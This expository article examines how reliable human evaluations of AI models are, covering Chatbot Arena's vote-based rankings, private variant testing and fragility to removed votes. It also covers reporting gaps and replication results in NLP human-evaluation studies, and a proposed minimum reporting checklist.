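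## Do public votes between anonymous chatbots give a sound ranking?

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is the best-known human study of AI models. Anyone can be a rater on the website, which opened in 2023. A visitor types any question or request, and two unnamed models answer it side by side. The visitor votes for one of the answers, for a tie or for "both are bad", and then sees which models wrote them. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) report in *Chatbot Arena* that the site had collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people by January 2024.

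Arena doesn't count votes that people cast after seeing the models' names, according to its *FAQ*. The site also discards conversations in which the user tries to make a model identify itself, although a regular visitor may still recognise a model by its style.

### From votes to scores

Arena turns the votes into a score for each model with a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. In the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that model A beats model B depends only on the difference between their scores, a and b:

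P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)).

The site chooses the scores that make the recorded votes most probable, counting a tie as half a win for each model. It then converts these scores to the chess rating scale, where a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1 and a lead of 100 points means a 64% chance of winning.

Leads at the top are much smaller than that. In the first week of September 2026, the two highest-ranked text models had 1507 ± 5 points from 27,189 votes and 1505 ± 4 from 72,099, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary by the Chinese news site 凤凰网. A two-point lead means voters would prefer the first model 50.3% of the time. If the two errors are independent, the lead has a standard error of 3.3 points, so the order of the two models could easily be due to chance. Detecting a true two-point lead with 80% power would take about 236,000 votes that compare those two models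 directly. The twelfth-ranked model was only 18 points behind the first, so voters would prefer the leader to it 52.6% of the time.

Arena now shows a "rank spread" next to each model's rank, the range of places the model could occupy given all the models' confidence intervals. The spread is more informative than the rank, but headlines about a new number one tend to omit it.

### Weighting by the chance of being shown

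If the formula describes voters well, it doesn't matter much which models they compare. Suppose A beats B in two votes out of three, and B beats C equally often. A's score is then about 120 points above B's, and B's is about 120 points above C's. The formula predicts that A would beat C 80% of the time, even if no voter has compared the two.

Real win rates may not follow such a neat pattern. In the next example, A narrowly beats B, but B beats C much more often than A does. The site pairs A with B most often.

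| Pair | First model wins | Chance of being shown | Votes | Weight of each vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 55% | 80% | 8,000 | 1.25 |
| A against C | 60% | 10% | 1,000 | 10 |
| B against C | 80% | 10% | 1,000 | 10 |

No set of three scores can reproduce all these win rates, so the fit is a compromise that depends most on the pair with the most votes. With C fixed at zero, A scores 160 and B scores 135. Chiang and colleagues corrected for this by weighting each vote by one over the chance that its pair was shown, as survey researchers do. Each pair then counts as 10,000 votes, and the order reverses, with B at 160 and A at 135.

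Neither order is simply right. The weighted scores estimate how the models would score if every pair were equally common, but someone choosing between A and B would probably care more that voters prefer A. If C had never been on the site, A would lead by 35 points. The ranking therefore depends partly on which other models are in it, even with weighting. Weighting also reduces precision, because by Kish's formula the 10,000 weighted votes are only as precise as about 4,200 equally weighted ones.

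Chiang and colleagues showed some pairs of chatbots more often than others because they chose the pairs whose next vote would reduce uncertainty most. In a simulation, random pairing needed 54% more votes to estimate the win rates equally well, but only 5% more to estimate the scores.

It is less clear how consistently the site applied the weights in its early years. Huang, Shen and colleagues reproduced the calculation from a notebook Arena published in 2024, and it has weights for ties but none for pairs of models. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records an "improved reweighting scheme" from July 2025, which weights votes inversely to how often a matchup appears. This widened the confidence intervals, as it should. The code is now public in LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which also includes the optional adjustment for length and formatting introduced by LMSYS (2024), the group that started the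 site.

Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, describes sampling as "typically uniform", with adjustments. An earlier version from April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, mentioned showing new and leading models more often. Both say the scores "remain unbiased" however the site sets the sampling probabilities. That is reasonable if it means only that showing some pairs more often does not favour any model. It is too strong for the ranking as a whole, because the site controls which models are paired but not who votes or what they ask.

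### Voters and prompts

Chiang and colleagues expected most users to be hobbyists and researchers, and warned that prompts typed into a chat page might not resemble the work that businesses give to models. To correct for this, analysts would need to know how Arena's users differ from the people a claim is about, and how those differences affect their votes. The site could ask voters about their jobs, but it would have no votes to weight from lawyers who never visit.

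Anyone can vote as often as they like, and one person's votes are not independent because they reflect the same tastes. This probably doesn't matter for most voters, because the average in the early data was 2.7 votes each and few people would have seen the same model twice. Heavy users could matter more. If everyone who judged a model did so 20 times, with a correlation of 0.1 between one person's votes, the true variance would be 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9 times the variance calculated by assuming independence. An interval of ±5 points should then be about ±8.5.

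People voting on their own prompts also have no gold label and don't have to check anything. To test the votes, Chiang and colleagues asked graduate students to fact-check answers from GPT-4-Turbo and two weaker models. The students spent three to five minutes on each pair. They agreed with the original voters 73–83% of the time and with each other 79–90% of the time. They preferred GPT-4-Turbo to Llama-2-13B in 87–89% of cases, compared with 81% for the voters. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the gap in agreement to voters who made mistakes or missed factual errors.

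This is fairly good evidence that the crowd can recognise a much better model. It provides little evidence about models a few points apart, where the order could change if voters miss one model's errors slightly more often than the other's.

### Publishing the best of many variants

Singh, Nan and colleagues audited the site in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), using data on two million votes, 243 models and 42 providers from January 2024 to April 2025. Most of them worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, as they disclose. They found that companies could test unreleased variants under code names and publish only the score of the one they released. Meta tested 27 variants on the main leaderboard before releasing Llama 4, and Google had ten active over the same months.

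They also found that some models were sampled far more often than others. On their busiest days, individual models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of votes, while the highest figure for Reka, a small company, was 3.3%. Weighting the votes correctly would prevent this from biasing the scores, but a model with ten times as many votes as another has a confidence interval about a third as wide. Its developer may also receive more prompts to train on.

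Choosing the best of several scores inflates the result even when all the model variants are identical. Each score is the model's true score plus sampling error, and the highest score usually has a positive error. The highest of 20 scores with standard deviation s is on average about 1.9s above the mean. Singh and colleagues simulated this effect but report its size as about 50 points from 20 variants in one place and about 100 points from ten in another. More variants should give a larger gain, so the two figures can't come from the same simulation settings.

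Arena replied that the size of the simulated gain depended on a spread the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. It estimated the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said it would shrink towards zero as new votes arrived. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. With 3,000 votes against well-measured opponents of similar strength, a score has a standard error of about 6.3 points, so the best of 50 identical variants would gain about 14 points by chance.

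Whether the ranking is sound depends heavily on the number of votes. The site requires at least 1,000 votes per model. With that many, the standard error is about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical variants would gain about 22 points by chance. If that variant then received 9,000 more votes, the gain would fall to about two points. A model that the site soon retires might never get enough new votes for this to happen.

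Collecting new votes for the winning variant removes only the part of its lead that came from luck. If the true scores of the 27 variants had a standard deviation of 20 points, the winner of a 1,000-vote test would score about 46 points above the average variant. About 35 of those points would reflect a real difference and would remain after any number of new votes. Arena regards this as a benefit, since the test has helped the company find its best model. The objection is that a company with 27 attempts can fit its model to these voters' tastes much more closely than a company with one, so the ranking compares a model selected from 27 variants with another developer's only model.

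The selected model may also differ from the one the public gets. Meta's high-scoring Llama 4 entry was an experimental version customised for human preference. Arena said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made this clearer, and Arena added the publicly downloadable version to the site.

Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's models, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Arena correctly replied that the confidence intervals overlapped. The gap of 17 points is only 1.1 standard errors, so the experiment doesn't show a fault in the scoring. It does illustrate the selection problem, because a company that always published the higher of two such scores would gain about six points on average.

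Part of the dispute is over what counts as an open model. Arena objected that the audit put open models' share of the data at 8.8%, when the true figure was 40.9%. The 8.8% figure covers only fully open-source models. The published paper reports 8.9% for these and another 29.7% for other models with public weights. The total, 38.6%, is close to Arena's figure.

The data also establish that companies tested many private variants and that the site showed some models far more often than others. Arena accepts both points but defends the practices. It is harder to determine whether every developer had the same opportunity. Arena says that anyone could submit variants, but Singh and colleagues found none from academic labs. Those labs might not have known they could submit variants, or might have had none to test. It is also unknown how much Meta gained, because the scores of the other 26 variants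 are private.

It is also unclear how much developers gain from training on Arena's data. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, raising the share of Arena data in the training mix from zero to 70% increased a model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena pointed out that an automatic judge decided those wins on a fixed set of 500 prompts. The test's results correlate closely with Arena's scores across models, but a model trained to do well on one may not improve equally on the other, and only new human votes could show whether it does.

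### Removing two votes

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change a leaderboard. They estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and recalculated the scores exactly. In a released set of 57,477 Arena votes, removing two votes (0.003%) changed the top model from GPT-4-0125-preview to GPT-4-1106-preview.

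In both votes, GPT-4-1106-preview had lost to a model ranked below 40th. Such upsets have a lot of influence on Bradley–Terry scores, because a vote moves a score roughly in proportion to how surprising the result is. If a model is expected to win 90% of the time, one loss lowers its score about as much as nine wins raise it.

A ranking can have narrow confidence intervals and still depend on two votes. An interval describes how much a score would vary if the site collected a new random sample, while Huang and colleagues chose the votes whose removal would change the ranking most. Two simple contests between A and B show how different the results of resampling and targeted removal can be.

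| Votes for A | Votes for B | 95% interval for A's share | Votes for A to remove before B leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,001 | 4,999 | 49.0% to 51.0% | 3 (0.03%) |
| 504,000 | 496,000 | 50.3% to 50.5% | 8,001 (0.8%) |

In the first contest, the interval is narrow but includes 50%, so the votes did not justify saying that A was ahead. Arena's two GPT-4 models were also too close to rank. When Huang and colleagues removed a random 1% of the votes, the top model stayed on top in 77% of trials. Random removal on this scale typically moves a gap by about a tenth of its standard error, so the original gap must have been only about 7% of one standard error. A reader could have seen from the confidence intervals alone that the models were tied.

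Huang and colleagues repeated the test on ranks that treat models with overlapping intervals as tied. Removing 29 votes (0.05%) then let another model into the group tied for first place. This fragility is milder, since any rule with a sharp cutoff will have some models close to the cutoff.

In the second contest, A's lead is eight standard errors and can't be chance. Yet it fails a rule of thumb from Huang and colleagues' conference slides, that a finding is questionable if removing less than 1% of the data would change it. With enough votes, every small but real lead fails that rule. A ranking of professional basketball teams fails it too, as removing 17 of 109,892 games changed the top team. On MT-bench, a smaller test with expert raters and carefully written questions, changing the top model required removing 92 of 3,355 votes, or 2.7%. Huang and colleagues suggest that better questions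 and raters explain this, but MT-bench also has only six models, which leaves fewer opportunities for a near-tie.

The rule is more useful as a test of how much a result depends on every vote being honest and careful. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work in which a few hundred manipulated votes among 1.7 million could significantly change the top of the ranking. Confidence intervals do not protect against this, because they assume that votes are independent draws from the population of interest, and votes from a coordinated campaign are not. A campaign could even narrow the interval by adding votes while it moves the score. Careless voting breaks the same assumption. Huang and colleagues also cite a study in which replacing 10% of votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places.

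### What the site has changed

Since mid-2025, Arena has changed how it handles several of these problems. In July 2025 it strengthened its filter for repeated prompts, which limits how often the most common ones can count and removes about 10% of votes. In September 2025 it added a filter for people with statistically anomalous voting patterns. It also began marking scores based on votes from anonymous testing as "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive after release. The label directly addresses the luck in choosing the best variant, although the policy no longer specifies the 2,000 new votes that Arena had proposed in its reply. In January 2026 Arena began applying its filters more consistently, and the rankings changed very little.

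Arena had been turning 10% of ordinary one-model chats into comparisons between two randomly chosen models, and in May 2026 it began counting those votes. This adds voters who came to use a chatbot rather than to judge one, and whose prompts are longer and harder. It also introduced two new biases, because these voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had just been talking to. Arena added a term for each bias to the Bradley–Terry calculation. That should work if the biases are about equally strong for all models, but a single term can't correct a preference for familiar answers that is stronger for one company's models than for another's.

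Since June 2026, a separate leaderboard has ranked models by what happens while they carry out tasks, such as whether users have to correct them. This avoids some weaknesses of votes, but the measures need checking too. Arena revised two of them within five months because they gave models no credit for avoiding mistakes.

The site has not adopted Singh and colleagues' first recommendation, to publish every score permanently. Developers may still test several variants and withdraw any of them, with no published limit on the number, so readers can't tell how many variants a developer tested before its new model took first place. Developers are also Arena's customers. Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business* that its paid evaluation service had reached an annualised revenue of $100 million by June 2026. That income gives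 the site a reason to keep private testing attractive, though it doesn't show that the rankings favour anyone.

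## How common are these errors in published studies?

Several surveys have found that published studies very often leave out details that readers need. Researchers have also found mistakes in the design or analysis of almost every study they examined closely, but they have examined only a handful. Conclusions seem to hold up better than these problems would suggest when someone repeats the study. In one large project, the repeated studies agreed with the originals about which of two systems was better roughly three times out of four.

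Most of this evidence comes from natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle language. Many of the systems tested are older and simpler than today's chatbots, but researchers collected and analysed people's judgments in much the same way as they do now.

### What papers leave out

Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, searched 9,172 papers from the main NLP conferences for studies in which people judged longer texts written by a model. They used language models to pick out 1,891 candidates, then drew a sample from 2024 and 2025 and read 284 papers in full. They recorded which of 20 details each paper reported, such as the instructions to raters, the raters' pay and how the researchers resolved disagreements.

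The median paper reported seven of the 20 details. Some details don't apply to every study, but Mei and colleagues expected most studies to report 15 or 16, and only five papers reported more than 13. Most papers gave the number of outputs (85%) and the number of raters (77%), but only about half included the guidelines for raters. Only 9% reported any statistical measure. None used a power analysis to choose the size of the study, which suggests that at most about 1% of all such papers do.

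Among papers that gave the number of raters, the median was three, and 20% had only two. In a paired test on raters, the difference between models must be at least 4.3 standard errors to reach significance with three raters, and 12.7 with two. The median number of outputs was 170. Even if raters judged 170 outputs from each of two models and every judgment were independent, the study would have 80% power only for a difference of about 15 percentage points or more.

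These figures measure what papers report, not whether their statistics are correct. Mei and colleagues gave credit for any mention of a detail, so a paper that used the wrong significance test would still get credit for reporting a statistical measure, and a sound study with a short write-up would score badly. Wen and colleagues' paper would probably score far above the median because it describes how raters were recruited, paid and screened and gives p-values, but readers can't reconstruct its sampling weights or tell how many judgments each output received.

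The individual percentages are also rough. In a test on only five papers, three of the coders agreed with the two lead researchers on 81% of yes-or-no questions. Mei and colleagues mistakenly give this figure as 73%. But even if the coders had missed a third of the statistical measures, the true share would be only about 14%.

Older surveys found similar gaps. *Best practices for the human evaluation of automatically generated text* (van der Lee, Gatt and colleagues, 2019) examined papers from two 2018 conferences. *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2023) examined 116 papers published between 2018 and 2022.

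A fourth survey, *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), covers benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to score their models. In it, 29 experts reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks.

| Survey | Papers | Number of raters missing or unclear | Any statistical test or measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| van der Lee and colleagues | Human evaluations, 2018 | 45% | 33% |
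| Belz and colleagues | Human evaluations, 2018–2022 | 51% | Not counted |
| Mei and colleagues | Human evaluations, 2024–2025 | 23% | 9% |
| Bean and colleagues | Benchmarks, 2018–2024 | Not counted | 16% |

Papers may have become better at stating the number of raters, but the table is not reliable evidence of change over time because the surveys cover different kinds of research. Mei and colleagues, for example, left out translation and code, and read only the first human evaluation in each paper. The apparent fall in statistical testing from 33% to 9% could come from such differences, or from different definitions of statistical testing.

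The benchmark figure is not an estimate for human studies, since only 13% of the benchmarks used human ratings and most scored at least some answers by checking for an exact match. It does show that researchers also neglect uncertainty in tests where collecting more data costs much less. Bean and colleagues also found that only 17% of benchmarks included any randomly chosen questions.

### Mistakes that came to light in repeated studies

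Readers of a paper can't see a mistake that its authors never noticed. People who repeat the study are more likely to find it, because they need the original files. The ReproHum project recruited labs around the world to repeat human evaluations in NLP, and Belz and colleagues describe how hard it was to find evaluations suitable for repeating.

Belz and colleagues began with 177 papers that contained the phrases "human evaluation" and "participants". They set aside 61, including any that would cost more than $2,000 to repeat or needed highly specialised raters such as doctors. Fewer than 5% of the other 116 gave enough public information to repeat the study. Belz and colleagues wrote to ask about all 116 and heard back about 45. Often a graduate student had moved on and nobody had kept the files. After several rounds of questions, they had full details for 20 experiments from 15 papers,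 or 13% of the 116.

Nobody can check a result when its files are lost, though the loss doesn't make the result wrong. Files that did exist often contained problems. Belz and colleagues chose six experiments to repeat and found flaws in five.

Mistakes in some published figures made systems look better or worse than they were. In another case, the researchers meant to shuffle the outputs but did it incorrectly. The paper also reported that raters did equal amounts of work, but the files showed that the amounts differed greatly. One team used improvised attention checks on some raters and barred those who failed from further work, but kept the judgments they had already made.

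Thomson, Reiter and Belz (2024) later reported flaws in all six experiments. Arvan and Parde (2025), in *ReproHum*, summarise the problems as coding errors, departures from good scientific practice and inaccurate reporting of results.

All six experiments had flaws, but six is a very small sample. Even if they had been selected at random, the true share with flaws could still be as low as 54%. The project team instead chose experiments that varied in the number of raters, task difficulty, and the raters' training or expertise. The experiments also came from researchers who had replied to emails and kept their files. Those researchers are probably more careful than average, so there is little reason to expect fewer flaws elsewhere.

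Some errors barely change a study's results. *The 2023 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz and Thomson, 2023) describes a study of software that flags words wrongly added to or left out of a translation. The original analysis script had a bug, so a lab that repeated the study ran its own data through both the faulty script and a corrected one. The share of flags that were real errors changed from 6.8% to 6.9% for additions and from 22.1% to 22.6% for omissions.

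A simpler mistake may have changed the main finding of another study. The study tested a new training method on two speech synthesisers, Tacotron and FastSpeech, by asking listeners which version sounded more natural.

| | Original study | Repeat with 157 raters |
|---|---|---|
| Tacotron: prefer new method | 52% | 29% |
| Tacotron: prefer old method | 11% | 29% |
| FastSpeech: prefer new method | 25% | 50% |
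| FastSpeech: prefer old method | 31% | 12% |

The repeat's results nearly match the original's if the names of the two synthesisers are swapped in one column, but without the swap they seem to contradict them completely. The swap raises the correlation between the two sets of percentages, including listeners with no preference, from 0.00 to 0.99. A second lab's results also fit better after a swap. Someone probably mislabelled the audio files, but Belz and Thomson could not establish what had happened or which scores belonged to which synthesiser. It is therefore uncertain which synthesiser the new method helped, although it clearly helped one of them.

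In a third study, three raters judged the same ten dialogue summaries, and the authors kept only the scores of the "most experienced" one. They didn't explain what kind of experience they meant, so the labs that repeated the study could not apply the rule. The labs instead tried each rater's scores in turn and found that the ranking of the systems could depend on which rater they used.

### How often the conclusions held

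In the first round of ReproHum, two labs repeated each of six experiments, and no repeat produced the same ranking of systems as the original on every quality that raters judged. In one experiment, raters compared five sources of basketball reports, including human writers and a simple fill-in-the-blanks template. The template came last for grammar in the original study and in one repeat but first in the other repeat, and Belz and Thomson couldn't explain why.

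For the next rounds, the project chose new experiments and corrected known problems before giving them to the labs. *The 2024 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz and Thomson, 2024) and *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) report 22 repeats of 15 experiments by the project's partner labs. For each pair of systems, both papers report whether the repeat gave the same result as the original. The totals below are sums of their figures.

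| Round | Repeats | Pairs with the same result | Repeats in which every pair matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 14 | 87 of 113 (77%) | 6 |
| 2025 | 8 | 29 of 41 (71%) | 5 |
| Both | 22 | 116 of 154 (75%) | 11 |

Ranking the systems at random would match about half the pairs, so 75% is only midway between chance and perfect agreement. However, the project counted every pair, whether or not the original study had claimed a difference, so some of the pairs that changed order were never real findings. In one experiment, three of the six systems had average scores between 4.90 and 4.97 on a seven-point scale, so their order was unlikely to stay the same.

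A repeat experiment can also fail to match the original because of problems in the repeat. In one of the 2025 experiments, two new raters checked scientific definitions from three systems for factual errors. The original raters had found errors in 16%, 33% and 67% of the systems' respective definitions. The new raters found errors in 57%, 51% and 54%, so they barely distinguished between the systems. Language models given the same task ranked the systems in the same order as the original raters. This is modest evidence that the original results were closer to the truth, although Belz and colleagues point out that the new raters may have been unusual rather than careless.

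Seven of the 15 experiments were repeated twice. The two repeats agreed with each other on 30 of 44 pairs (68%) and with the original on 69 of 88 (78%). Almost half of these pairs come from one experiment with seven systems, in which four raters judged only ten outputs from each system. Without that experiment, the figures are 83% and 85%. If flaws in the original studies were the main reason for the changed results, the corrected repeats should have agreed with each other more often than with the original. They did not, so a large part of the disagreement is probably ordinary sampling error, which correcting a script or a form does not reduce.

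Larger panels of raters generally produced more repeatable scores. Belz and colleagues compared scores across all three rounds by measuring how far the original and repeated scores spread around their average. In studies with seven or more raters, the spread was below 23% for 13 of the 14 qualities judged. In studies with fewer raters, it ranged from about 3% to 150%. This fits the statistical argument for more raters but doesn't prove it, because many of the studies with larger panels also gave raters an easier task, such as choosing between two outputs.

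Arvan and Parde, for example, repeated a study and got similar results. Raters compared four systems for rewording questions and chose the version closer in meaning to the original. On a scale from −100 to 100, the systems had first scored 58, −6, −12 and −39. In the repeat they scored 57, 1, −13 and −45, even though the raters came from a different website and received higher pay. There were 120 raters and 200 questions, and most of the gaps between systems were large.

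Scores are less stable than rankings. In one of the 2024 experiments, raters counted repetitions in texts from six versions of a system. In three of the versions, the original raters found none, while the new raters found 13, 9 and 10. In the two worst versions, the counts rose from 79 to 156 and from 41 to 84. The new raters apparently used a broader definition of repetition. They still agreed on which two versions were by far the worst, and their results matched the original for 11 of the 15 pairs of versions. Comparing scores from different studies is therefore much riskier than comparing systems within the same study.

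### Errors that the surveys did not count

None of these surveys counted how often researchers compare models only on each model's own right or wrong answers, or how often a significance test ignores differences between raters. Researchers have long known about the general problems. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*, reviewed 257 papers on how evaluation in NLP goes wrong. They cite warnings from 1998 and 2000 about tests that wrongly assume independence, and one from 2020 that small samples exaggerate the effects they detect. But they counted papers that discuss a problem, so their review doesn't show how many studies have it.

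Only 9% of the papers in Mei and colleagues' sample reported any statistical measure, so at most about 9% can have published a test that ignores raters. Reporting a difference between two models with no test at all is much more common.

When researchers do run tests, the choice of test often matters because of how the study was designed. In 83% of the 2018 papers that gave the relevant numbers, every rater judged every output, so a test that accounts for variation among only the raters or only the questions would understate the uncertainty. Even Arvan and Parde's careful repeat study used a test that accounted for questions but not for its 120 raters. The omission is very unlikely to have changed their conclusion because the differences they found were so large, but it could easily change the conclusion of a study with three raters and a small difference.

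The surveys contain almost no data on blinding either. The closest figure comes from Mei and colleagues, who found that 13% of the papers that described their raters, or about 9% of all the papers they read, had used the papers' own authors. Authors have an interest in the result and may recognise their own system's outputs. In the repetition study, for example, the original raters were its two authors. Their low counts probably reflect a narrow definition rather than favouritism, since they found fewer repetitions in all six versions, including the worst.

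Van der Lee and colleagues found that only 12.5% of papers reported design details such as the order of the outputs, randomisation or counterbalancing. Some of the others may have randomised the order without saying so.

These figures may not apply to medicine, where raters are often doctors and the traditions of experimental design are stronger. ReproHum excluded studies with such specialised raters. Mei and colleagues cite a review of healthcare studies by Awasthi and colleagues (2025) as evidence that human evaluation lacks standard procedures there too, but a lack of standards doesn't establish how many studies were unblinded or used small panels.

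Researchers know least about how many published conclusions would change if the same judgments were analysed better. ReproHum mostly collected new judgments, so its results combine the effects of new raters, corrected procedures and chance. Some individual cases are known. In the emoji study, for example, none of the 19 significant differences between models remained significant once the analysis treated the raters as a sample. Chandna and colleagues also challenged Wen and colleagues, but they re-examined the training rather than the human judgments. To estimate how often conclusions change, someone would have to collect the raw judgments from many studies, with a code for each rater and question, and analyse them in the same way. Even with the original authors' cooperation, ReproHum could not always get the raw judgments.

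## What should a study report so that readers can check its claim?

Wen and colleagues could have settled several of the doubts about their paper by adding a few sentences. Readers need each stratum's share of all questions to check the weights, the number of judgments per output to check the tests, and the source of the practice arguments to judge whether the screening was fair. Wen and colleagues must have had this information, but researchers could fully follow one of the existing reporting standards and still leave most of it out.

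### What existing standards ask for

*HEDS 3.0* (Belz and Thomson, 2025) presents the latest version of the Human Evaluation Datasheet, a long online form for recording how people judged a system's outputs. The 20 details that Mei and colleagues looked for in published papers can also serve as a checklist.

Medicine has two reporting standards of its own. CHART is for studies of chatbots that give health advice, but it doesn't cover randomised trials or studies that follow patients over time. Huo, Collins and colleagues drew up its 12 items and 39 subitems after reviewing 137 studies and surveying 531 people (*Reporting guideline for Chatbot Health Advice studies*, 2025). Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues introduced TRIPOD-LLM, which covers medical research on language models more broadly and has 50 subitems (*The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models*, 2025).

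The table compares the four standards. "Yes" means that complete answers would reveal the error, "partly" means that they would give readers a clue, and "no" means that readers could still miss it. These are judgments about the wording of each standard, and researchers can report more than it requires.

| Error | HEDS 3.0 | Mei and colleagues | CHART | TRIPOD-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbalanced sample averaged without weights | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |
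| Models compared only on their own wrong answers | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |
| Result depends on which raters were dropped | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
| One model always judged first | No | No | No | No |
| Raters told which model wrote an output | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
| Raters recognise a model whose name is hidden | No | No | Partly | No |
| Test ignores differences between raters | Partly | No | Yes | Partly |
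| Analysis chosen after seeing the results | Partly | No | Partly | Only in healthcare settings |
| Claim about a training method rests on one run | No | No | No | No |

HEDS has the most detailed question about sampling, with options for random, stratified and manual selection. But its stratified option describes a sample that mirrors the larger set, so researchers who deliberately over-sample some questions, as Wen and colleagues did, would have to choose "other". The form also doesn't ask for weights. It does ask whether researchers excluded raters who failed quality checks, but Belz and Thomson tell researchers not to count those raters. Wen and colleagues could therefore correctly enter 35 and 10 raters without mentioning that they started with 45 and 20.

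CHART is the only one of the four with an item specifically about blinding. *Reporting guidelines for chatbot health advice studies* (2025), the article that explains its items, suggests showing that blinding worked by measuring how well raters agree or by seeing how they score deliberately better and worse answers. Neither is a good test, because raters who recognise the models can still agree with one another and tell a good answer from a bad one. The article also defines the sample size as the number of independent responses from chatbots or clinicians. Researchers with 600 responses and two raters could therefore give a full account of their sample size without considering whether two raters are enough.

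A complete checklist doesn't mean a study is sound. The same article shows how to fill in CHART using an invented study, in which two of the researchers write the prompts and then rate the answers, knowing which chatbot produced them. The article says its examples illustrate reporting and are not models of good method. Researchers have begun to use the checklist in real studies. *A comparative evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented advice* includes a completed copy for its test of five chatbots on 60 questions about diabetic nerve pain.

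### A minimum report

The following eight items would let readers check for the errors in the table. They appear in the order readers need them.

1. The estimand: which people, questions and models the claim covers, what raters had to do and how long they had.
2. The source of the questions, how the researchers drew them, each stratum's share of the pool, the number drawn from it and the weights.
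3. Every exclusion of questions or raters, with the number, the reason and whether the researchers had seen any results when they decided. If the excluded raters gave judgments, the report should also give the result with those judgments included.
4. The assignment of outputs: how many each rater judged from each model, in what order, how many judgments each output received and whether anyone saw a question twice.
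5. What raters knew about the models, and how often they guessed correctly which model wrote an output.
6. The analysis: what counts as one data point, whether the test allows for variation between raters, questions or both, whether it uses the weights, and a confidence interval for the main result.
7. Results for all questions beside those for any subset, with separate counts for right and wrong outputs.
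8. The number of training runs, and how many other versions of each model the researchers tested before choosing the one they report.

The eight items are enough to judge whether the study's own evidence supports its claim, but repeating the study also requires the instructions, the rating form, the pay and the other details that HEDS covers.

### A methods paragraph that readers can check

A study can report most of this in one paragraph. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026), which examines how harmful text in a prompt affects a model's answers, has a paragraph that does this well. The researchers drew 80 answers from each of four strata, with a 0.125 chance of selection in every stratum. A reader can work out that each stratum held 640 answers and that the overall average needs no weights. The paragraph also lists what the raters could see and what was hidden from them, and reports that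 they disagreed on six of the 320 answers.

Mei and colleagues offer a paragraph about their own survey as a minimum template. It gives a good description of the people who read the papers, but it leaves out that the team sampled 356 papers and found that 72 didn't qualify. It also gives the period as 2023–2025, although the papers the team read in full came only from 2024 and 2025.

Here is a fuller example, for an invented study:

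> We estimated how much more often freelance programmers accept wrong answers from model B than from model A, on questions that both models get wrong. B is A after one training run, so the result describes only these two models and not the training method in general. Both models answered all 2,000 questions in our pool once. According to the answer key, both were right on 1,000 questions, only A on 100, only B on 300 and neither on 600. We drew 80, 40, 40 and 240 questions at random from these four groups and excluded none afterwards. We recruited 45 people, of whom three failed an attention check during practice, two withdrew before the main task and 40 finished. Each of the 40 judged ten outputs from each model in random order, with five minutes per output. Each model's ten included two, one, one and six from the four groups, in that order. Every output received one judgment, and nobody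 saw a question twice. A script assigned the outputs and removed the models' names. After their last judgment, raters guessed which model had written each of ten new outputs, and 208 of 400 guesses were right. Our main test was a paired t-test on each rater's false positive rates for the two models on questions that both got wrong. The differences averaged 15 points, with a standard deviation of 30. We registered this plan before collecting judgments and have released every judgment with codes for its rater and question.

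The invented study also reports these counts:

| Questions | Share of pool | Number drawn | A's outputs accepted | B's outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 50% | 80 | 64 | 68 |
| Only A right | 5% | 40 | 28 | 18 |
| Only B right | 15% | 40 | 12 | 32 |
| Both wrong | 30% | 240 | 72 | 108 |

A reader can first check the main result. The false positive rates are 72/240 (30%) and 108/240 (45%), a difference of 15 points. The standard error of that difference is 30/√40, or 4.7 points, which gives a p-value of about 0.003 and a 95% confidence interval from about 5 to 25 points. The exclusions can't have mattered much, since the average difference would still be 13.3 points if all five excluded people had shown no difference between the models. The raters' guesses were right 52% of the time, which is within one standard error of chance if the guesses are independent.

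The reader can also work out how often raters make mistakes overall, which the paragraph doesn't mention. Raters misjudged 28% of A's outputs and 36.5% of B's in the sample, but the sample has too many questions that both models got wrong, compared with the pool. Weighting each group by its share of the pool gives error rates of 25% for A and about 26% for B. That difference has a standard error of roughly 3.6 points, so the study gives no good evidence that raters make more mistakes overall with B.

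For every 100 questions, raters accept 13.5 wrong answers from A and about 15.8 from B, even though B gives ten fewer wrong answers. They also accept B's answers more often on the questions both models got right (85%, compared with 80% for A), so some of the rise in false positives comes from leniency. However, d′ falls from 1.37 to 1.16, which suggests that B's wrong answers may also be harder to tell from right ones. Readers can make these calculations only if the study reports both the four group sizes and the counts for right answers.

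### Preregistration

Researchers preregister a study by depositing a dated copy of their plan in a public register before they collect data. Readers can then compare the plan with the published analysis. Belz and Thomson recommend filling in HEDS when the design is final and changing it afterwards only if circumstances require it, for example if fewer raters turn up than expected. *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) gives 20 questions from an earlier version of HEDS and points out that researchers can fill in most of that version before the study begins.

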